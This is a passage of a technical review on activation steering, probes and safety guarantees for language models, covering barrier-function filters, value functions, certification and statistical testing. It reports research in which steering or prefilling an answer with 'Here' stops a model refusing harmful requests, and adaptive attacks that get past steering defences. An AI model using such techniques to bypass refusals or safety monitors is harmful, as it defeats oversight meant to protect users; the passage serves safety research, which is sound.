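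In three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for reading were closer to the probe end than the best directions for steering were. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. For truthfulness, however, the best probe changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from this formula, so LiSeCo's trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

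The difference of averages does not always steer best. Bajwa and Poesio found that it did for deception and high-stakes situations, but a trained probe did better for sycophancy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON and another for plain text. The difference of averages separated those cases best, but it scored only 0.156 on steering success and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separately trained probes exceeded 0.65 in six of eight cases.

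Sometimes no direction works well for steering. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found directions from which empathy could be read, but steering along them shifted automated empathy scores at most partially. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable signal of correctness into an edit. The outputs changed, but no method consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small. By contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction for correctness that did affect answers. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive one changed the result by 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Readable directions can therefore be causal, and comparing them with random edits of the same size is a good way to check.

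An edit can also change how the model describes a text without changing its behaviour much, so the model's replies need to be checked separately. Bajwa and Poesio steered a model's activations on low-stakes conversations and asked it whether the stakes were high. At the strongest setting, its answer moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between its answers for low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, an AI judge's score for high-stakes behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

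### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering may also produce an activation unlike any that the probe could have been trained on. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, in general, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering. They build on an earlier theorem that different prompts lead to different activations with probability one when the model's initial weights come from a continuous random distribution. This property still holds after a finite amount of training.

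A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so there are finitely many prompts, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost surely not produce another. Mishra and colleagues prove this first for random steering vectors and then for differences of averages, which need a separate argument because they depend on the model's weights. A third theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to make one steered activation match a natural one, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

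The proofs assume that the network's functions are smooth enough to equal their Taylor series near every point, which holds for common choices such as GELU. For differences of averages, they also assume that each of the two sets of example prompts has at least two members, that prompt lengths vary, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat models, whose prompts all begin with the same formatting tokens, although Mishra and colleagues say that practical datasets meet all these conditions. The conclusion probably still holds, because the cases that the proof works out in detail seem to need weaker assumptions.

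For LiSeCo, we can get a similar result without any of these assumptions. A layer has finitely many natural activations, so they have finitely many probe scores. Every activation that LiSeCo corrects from above has a score of exactly αmax. Unless αmax is one of the natural scores, none of these corrected activations can equal a natural one.

The theorem is easy to prove because it rules out only exact equality between steered and natural activations. An edit of one part in a billion would satisfy it while changing nothing of interest. The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the activations are, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. They also note that it doesn't cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory.

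Mishra and colleagues do measure distances in their experiments. They took three models of about one billion parameters or fewer and steered them either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. An algorithm that tries every vocabulary token at each position recovered the prompts from natural activations, but found no match for steered activations at the first token. The nearest natural activations mostly belonged to the original prompt, and running the model on that prompt gave unsteered answers. This search covers only prompts of the same length, so they also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. In Llama-3.2-1B, 32 or more examples often overcame the refusal, but moved the activations further from the steered ones.

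Prompts can still produce the same behaviour as steering, since different activations can lead to the same text. In the same paper, forcing Llama-3.2-1B to begin its answer with "Here" raised the share of harmful requests it didn't refuse from 16% to 96%, almost as high as the 98% under steering.

The theorem implies that a test on natural activations never includes a steered one, so a probe's accuracy on steered activations has to be tested separately. The probe may still be accurate on them. Probes often handle activations from new prompts well, even though those were also absent from training. Accuracy on steered activations depends on how far the edit moves them and in which direction.

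Natural activations tend to lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and a long enough straight edit leaves it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steered models on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Straight edits produced output probabilities far from the models' normal ones, while edits along a fitted surface kept them close. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same contrast when steering the probabilities a model assigns to the next token. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also describes stronger edits as moving further off the manifold, but it assumes this to model the loss of capability, so it isn't independent evidence.

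### Would retraining or a nonlinear probe help?

One could retrain the probe on steered activations, and this should work in the two-coordinate example. Activations near (0.94, 0.45) still lead to toxic text, so if we label them as toxic, the new probe has to give more weight to the first coordinate, which is the one that matters.

However, the labels have to come from the text. In the example with 100 activations, the old probe passes all 14 edited ones, so using its scores as labels would teach the new probe the same mistakes. The new data must also separate the attribute from whatever accompanies it. Jayabahu's probe recovered when its training data included conversations with rivals, but it also had about twice as many examples, so the variety may not fully explain the recovery.

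Retraining a probe on the wrong data can make it worse. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and refitted the probe for each, using only ally conversations. The refitted probes' AUROC on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe fitted once, on a reference instruction, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the old one scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations, so checking only those would not have shown which probe was better.

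Retraining the probe also moves its boundary, so the method makes new edits and produces activations that the retrained probe hasn't seen. One can repeat the cycle until the probe's errors on fresh samples of steered text stop changing. None of the studies above does this, so it is an open question whether the errors would stop changing in practice. Even if they did, the result would be an error rate measured on a sample of prompts, and LiSeCo's theorem would not strengthen it.

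Nonlinear probes can fit boundaries that linear probes can't. Kortukov and colleagues found that nonlinear probes usually reduced the average error in predicting future behaviour by only a few percentage points. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested linear and nonlinear probes of language learners' proficiency. In one model, the linear probe lost accuracy after layer 25, which suggests the information had taken a nonlinear form there, but the probes didn't generalize to new collections of texts. BarrierSteer's curved boundaries did better than flat ones but didn't reliably withstand the adaptive attack.

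A nonlinear probe's curved boundary also has a nearest point, and an edit can cross it there without changing the text. DeepFool changed the predictions of nonlinear image classifiers with tiny edits to the images. More flexibility helps when the probe's shape was the problem, but it doesn't distinguish features that affect the text from features that only correlate with it.

Another option is to use the probe to choose between sentences instead of editing activations. Kortukov and colleagues sample several candidates for each next sentence and keep the one whose activation best predicts the desired behaviour. The probe is then applied only to activations the model produced without edits, so the third shift largely disappears. Choosing the top-scoring candidate still favours sentences that the probe scores too highly, but only among sentences the model might have written anyway. In their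 tests, this method steered the models with almost no loss of quality, and for gpt-oss-20b it worked on two datasets where activation steering had failed.

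## What would a guarantee about the generated text require?

Researchers have tried to get guarantees about the generated text by bounding how much the later layers can change the result of steering, restricting which tokens the model may choose, learning to predict how a text will turn out, or testing the steered system as a whole.

### Bounding the later layers

A function has Lipschitz bound K if any two inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most K·r apart. If layers 16 to 32 had a small Lipschitz bound, any activation close to one that produces harmless next-token probabilities would produce nearly the same probabilities, as long as the attention cache was the same.

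The simplest way to bound how much a stack of layers can amplify a change is to multiply the bounds of the individual layers, but the result quickly becomes loose. With a bound of 1.2 per layer, the bound for 20 layers is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. By this bound, an uncertainty of 0.1 in the activation could grow to as much as 3.8.

The true factor may be far smaller than the product of the layers' bounds, because a difference grows by that product only if every layer stretches it as much as it can. Suppose odd layers multiply the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.5, and even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 1.2, but each pair of consecutive layers multiplies both coordinates by 0.6. After 20 layers, any difference has shrunk to 0.6% of its original size, while the product of the bounds allows it to grow 38-fold.

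Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the Lipschitz bound low by limiting the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. In practice, this model stayed far from the worst case its bound allows. On one batch of text, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, doubt that a capable model can have a low bound, because a low bound prevents attention from focusing sharply on single tokens.

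Reachable sets give tighter results. A reachable set contains every activation that can occur at a layer when the input varies within a given range. Verifiers usually can't compute it exactly, so they enclose it in a simpler shape, one operation at a time, which also loses information. For example, suppose one component adds x² to a reading and another adds 1 − x², with x between −1 and 1. Each can add up to 1, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 2, even though together they always add exactly 1.

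*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies this loss for a single attention head. It bounds how far the head can move a reading along a chosen direction, which could be a probe's weight vector. LiSeCo would need a similar bound for the layers above it. Finding the exact worst case is easy when the query is fixed, but NP-hard when the query and the tokens it attends to can all vary, which means no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. On the heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard methods, and its error shrinks with the square of the input range. But the bound covers only one head, and an attribute can return through many heads and through the feedforward networks.

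The largest transformer with a certified next token so far seems to be GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let every coordinate of the input embeddings vary by up to 0.002 and checked whether the most probable next token could change. For the larger GPT-2 medium, they let the coordinates vary by up to 0.0005 and certified only which token an attention head in the second layer attends to most. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, and no method could certify a larger share.

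| What must not change | Model | Certified | No change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, among the 20 likeliest | GPT-2 small | 90% | 90% |
| Next token, full vocabulary | GPT-2 small | 40% | not given |
| Main target of attention, second layer | GPT-2 small | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Main target of attention, second layer | GPT-2 medium | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Beyond the first layer, these certificates are not quite proofs, because they rely on an error estimated from samples, which can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues replace the earlier layers with a linear approximation and multiply its estimated error by a safety factor of up to 2. They call the results sound, and a search of 450 cases found no counterexample. They also have a strict formula for the error, but it gives looser bounds.

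The certified ranges are also tiny. They are 0.001 to 0.002, or 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified set contains no prompt except the original one. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that such certificates provide no meaningful information outside the certified range, and proposes reachable sets that have tighter bounds but hold only with a measured probability. LiSeCo's allowed region is unbounded, so a certificate for all of it would have to cover activations arbitrarily far apart.

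Bounds on the layers are useful only for guarantees about prompts that nobody has run yet. For a single known prompt, running the remaining layers gives the exact next-token probabilities with the steering included.

### Restricting the choice of tokens

The model already computes these probabilities, so a decoder can apply the constraint to them directly. To force a date into the form 2026-12-05, it allows only digits in the first four places, then only a hyphen, and so on. Grammar-constrained decoding generalises this by setting a token's probability to zero at each step if choosing it would make a valid text impossible to complete.

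By the chain rule, a text that contains a forbidden token then has probability zero. This strictly guarantees that the output contains no forbidden token, whatever the prompt, sampling rule or activations, though a text that reaches the length limit may still be incomplete. The decoder only needs a program that decides whether a partial text can still be completed into a valid one. Such programs exist for dates, JSON and lists of banned words, but not for toxicity.

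For properties like toxicity, a classifier has to take the program's place. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, introduced a barrier function of this kind, and extended the work in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). The state is the text itself, and the barrier h(x) is positive when a sentiment classifier rates text x as more positive than neutral or negative. The filter keeps a candidate token t only if

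h(x followed by t) ≥ γ·h(x),

where γ is between 0 and 1. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change to the distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that makes the condition certain to hold.

With γ = 0.8, each score must be at least 80% of the one before it, so a text that scores 0.5 now must score at least 0.4 after the next token. A text that starts with a positive score therefore never gets a negative one. BarrierSteer's theorem left out how one token leads to the next, but here the dynamics are known exactly, because the next text is the current text plus one token, so forward invariance is as meaningful here as it was in the example of the car and the wall.

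As with the car, an acceptable action has to exist. The proof assumes that at least one token meets the condition, since otherwise there would be nothing to rescale. The filter checks tokens from most to least probable until 30 pass. Miyaoka and Inoue tested it with Llama 3 8B on 50 openings that the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way, generating up to 30 new tokens for each. GPT-5-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

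| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Positiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

The theorem guarantees a non-negative classifier score in every filtered row, but the judge's ratings improved only modestly for γ up to 0.8. Part of the gap may come from the judge's instructions, which heavily weight how often positive words appear. At γ = 1, the score is not allowed to fall, and one text ended in a string of cheerful hashtags.

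The classifier is also poorly suited to fragments, because its developers trained it on whole texts. A filter that sees "You are clumsy" may block it, although the rest of the sentence could praise the person. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tried a version that scores three tokens at a time. *RBCBF* instead rolls the text back. It treats a violation as the result of risk that has built up over the preceding tokens, and uses that buildup to choose where to intervene.

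A safety margin can absorb some classifier error. Suppose people would rate a text's toxicity between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5, and the classifier is never off by more than 0.1. Keeping the classifier's score below 0.4 then keeps the human rating below 0.5. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* to justify replacing a classifier with a smooth approximation. The same arithmetic would work for human ratings, but the error bound would have to hold for every text the filter might check, so high average accuracy isn't enough. If the classifier gives a single oddly spelled insult 0.05 and people would rate it 0.9, the error bound is at least 0.85, which is too large for any margin below the 0.5 limit to absorb.

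Singh and colleagues' main theorem applies to an idealised transformer that treats depth as continuous time and has no causal masking or sampling. They write that their guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The review *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes similar filters less carefully, as "ensuring the generated text will not violate specified safety constraints", although toxicity there means a classifier's score.

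### Predicting how the text will turn out

A filter that scores partial texts reacts to what the model has already written. A value function instead estimates, from the current state, what will happen by the end. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced a method called RE-Control that learns such a function V from the model's last-layer activations. A separate reward model scores each finished response, and V has to satisfy the Bellman equation:

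V(current state) = average of V(next state), with V = reward at the end.

V is therefore the expected reward of the finished text. The probe in LiSeCo's Lemma C.1 would have to match this kind of quantity. While the model writes, RE-Control moves the vector just before the unembedding a few small steps in the direction that raises V fastest, so no later layer can undo the edit.

With a perfect V, this would give a guarantee about the finished text. If the reward is 1 for a harmless text and 0 for a harmful one, V is the probability that the finished text will be harmless. Suppose V is 0.90 at the start and an edit raises it to 0.92. V then averages 0.92 after the next token, and later edits can only raise it. The finished text is therefore harmless with a probability of at least 0.92.

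Errors in V quickly weaken this guarantee. If the learned function can be off by 0.01 in either direction, an edit that seems to leave V unchanged could lower the true value by 0.02. Over 100 edited tokens, the possible loss adds up to 2, so the lower bound on the probability falls below zero and is useless. A loss this large requires the worst-case error at every step, but searching for states with a high predicted value favours states where the prediction is too high.

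Kong and colleagues saw signs of this. On Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 preferred RE-Control's responses to the dataset's reference answers 75.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the unsteered model. As they increased the step size, the reward rose and then fell. With excessive settings, the coherence and diversity scores dropped almost to zero. They therefore keep the edits small, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction but also limits what steering can achieve.

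RE-Control learns V from responses that the model wrote without steering. This takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports 349,000 prompts for one dataset. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) adds training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which may improve V's predictions but doesn't bound their error on edited states.

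An average can also hide rare disasters, so Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, learn the worst moment instead. They give each point in a text a safety margin ℓ, which is zero or negative if the text so far counts as harmful. The value of a state is the lowest margin from there to the end:

V(now) = the smaller of ℓ(now) and V(next).

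If the margins of the next four tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, V is already −0.1 at the first token because of the third token's margin, so it signals the harm two tokens before it occurs. Control engineers call the set of states with V ≤ 0 a backward reachable tube. When V falls below a threshold, the method tries random edits within a fixed distance and applies the one with the highest predicted V.

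This simple form of the tube requires the current state to determine the future. Karnik and Bansal therefore assume greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling. They also use only the last token's layer-20 activation as the state and leave out the attention cache, so V is at best an estimate. In their formal definition, no control can prevent failure from inside the tube. But the function they learn describes the model without steering, so steering may still prevent failure after the alarm goes off.

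On Llama-2-7B, the version trained by reinforcement learning flagged 98.5% of unsafe completions but also 25% of safe ones. If 14% of responses are unsafe, as they were for this model on one test set, about three in five flagged responses are actually safe. In those cases, the method edits activations that needed no correction.

Correcting unsafe text was harder than detecting it. Among prompts that led to unsafe responses without steering, steering made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the responses safe. For Llama it was 73%, so about a quarter stayed unsafe even though the monitor misses very few. The same offensive-language classifier, trained on tweets, defines the failures, supplies the training labels and scores the results, so a response that people find offensive but the classifier doesn't flag counts as a success at all three stages. Some successes are also barely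 usable, such as a steered continuation that invited the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

These methods use a suitable quantity, because a value function describes the whole remaining text, whereas the tracking bound for Activation-LQR ends at the last layer. But they have no bound on the prediction error, and without one the theorem about V doesn't guarantee anything about the text.

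### Reaching a state and avoiding one

Research on controllability does not by itself provide such guarantees, because it concerns which states a model can reach. A state is reachable if at least one input leads to it, whereas safety requires that no input leads to a bad state, or at least that the controller can prevent this whatever the user types. Kong and colleagues recount that Soatto and colleagues studied in 2023 whether prompts can steer a language model to any "meaningful" sentence, and that Bhargava and colleagues then extended the analysis to arbitrary sentences.

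The k–ε controllability described earlier measures how widely short prompts can steer a model's output. High controllability doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid harmful text, just as a car's ability to reach every street doesn't guarantee that it will stay off the pavement. It can even be bad for safety, because if a short prompt can elicit almost any text, a user can write one that elicits harmful text.

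A controllability result that covered steering edits instead of the prompt could show that such edits can bring the model back from a bad state. The controller would still have to detect the bad state and choose the right edit.

### Testing the steered system

One can also treat the whole system, including its probe, edits, later layers and sampling, as a black box and look only at the text it generates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier with no access to the model's inner workings must, in the worst case, try every input. That is impossible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ prompts of just five tokens.

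A random sample can still bound the failure rate. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

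This bound applies to finished texts, so it already includes the effects of later layers and sampled tokens, and there is no need to multiply per-token failure rates. It also doesn't depend on any theorem about steering, so an unsteered model that passed the same test would have the same guarantee.

The 1% bound assumes that the test's trials are independent and that the judge recognises every failure. If the 300 replies come from 30 conversations and failures tend to cluster within a conversation, the effective sample size is closer to 30, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If the trials are independent but the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the 1% bound becomes 1.25%.

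Choosing the steering strength on the same data causes another problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each on its own 300 prompts, and every setting has a true failure rate of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one setting shows no failures, so choosing that setting and reporting its zero failures would be misleading. The simplest solution is to test the chosen setting again on new prompts.

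Conformal risk control is a way to choose the setting and keep a guarantee. Take n test prompts and a control that runs from lenient to strict, and count the failures at each setting. Then choose the most lenient setting for which

(number of failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability of failure on a new prompt is then at most α. With 300 prompts and α = 2%, the chosen setting may have up to 5 failures, since (5 + 1)/(300 + 1) is just under 2%. This probability is an average over possible test samples as well as new prompts, so it doesn't give 95% confidence that the chosen setting has a failure rate below 2%.

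The standard proof for conformal risk control requires that making the control stricter never turns a success into a failure. Steering strength doesn't reliably meet this requirement. On Gemma, for instance, raising BarrierSteer's strength above 0.1 let more adaptive attacks through. A threshold for withholding finished responses does meet it, if withholding counts as safe, because a stricter threshold withholds more responses without changing their text. One could therefore steer at a fixed strength, score each finished response, and use conformal risk control to set the threshold. The guarantee would hold even if the score were inaccurate, but the system would withhold more good responses.

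Conformal risk control also requires the test prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Prompts drawn at random from the same stream of users meet this condition. If the test used short English questions, the result doesn't carry over to long conversations or to Japanese. Developers also have to test again when the users or the model change.

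An attacker deliberately breaks the condition by searching for prompts on which the system fails. For example, BarrierSteer had no failures against familiar attacks on Gemma, but it had some against the adaptive attack. Including adaptive attacks in the test helps, but the bound then covers only attackers who search in the same way and with the same effort.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a model's whole output distribution is nearly the same as that of a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine that existing tools can analyse. If the absolute differences in probability, summed over all texts, are at most ε, the probability of any kind of text differs by at most ε/2. A proof about the automaton would then carry over to the language model with a known error. So far, their construction of the automaton covers a transformer with one layer, and it requires a table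 with a row for every string up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, strings of just two tokens need more than 16 billion rows.
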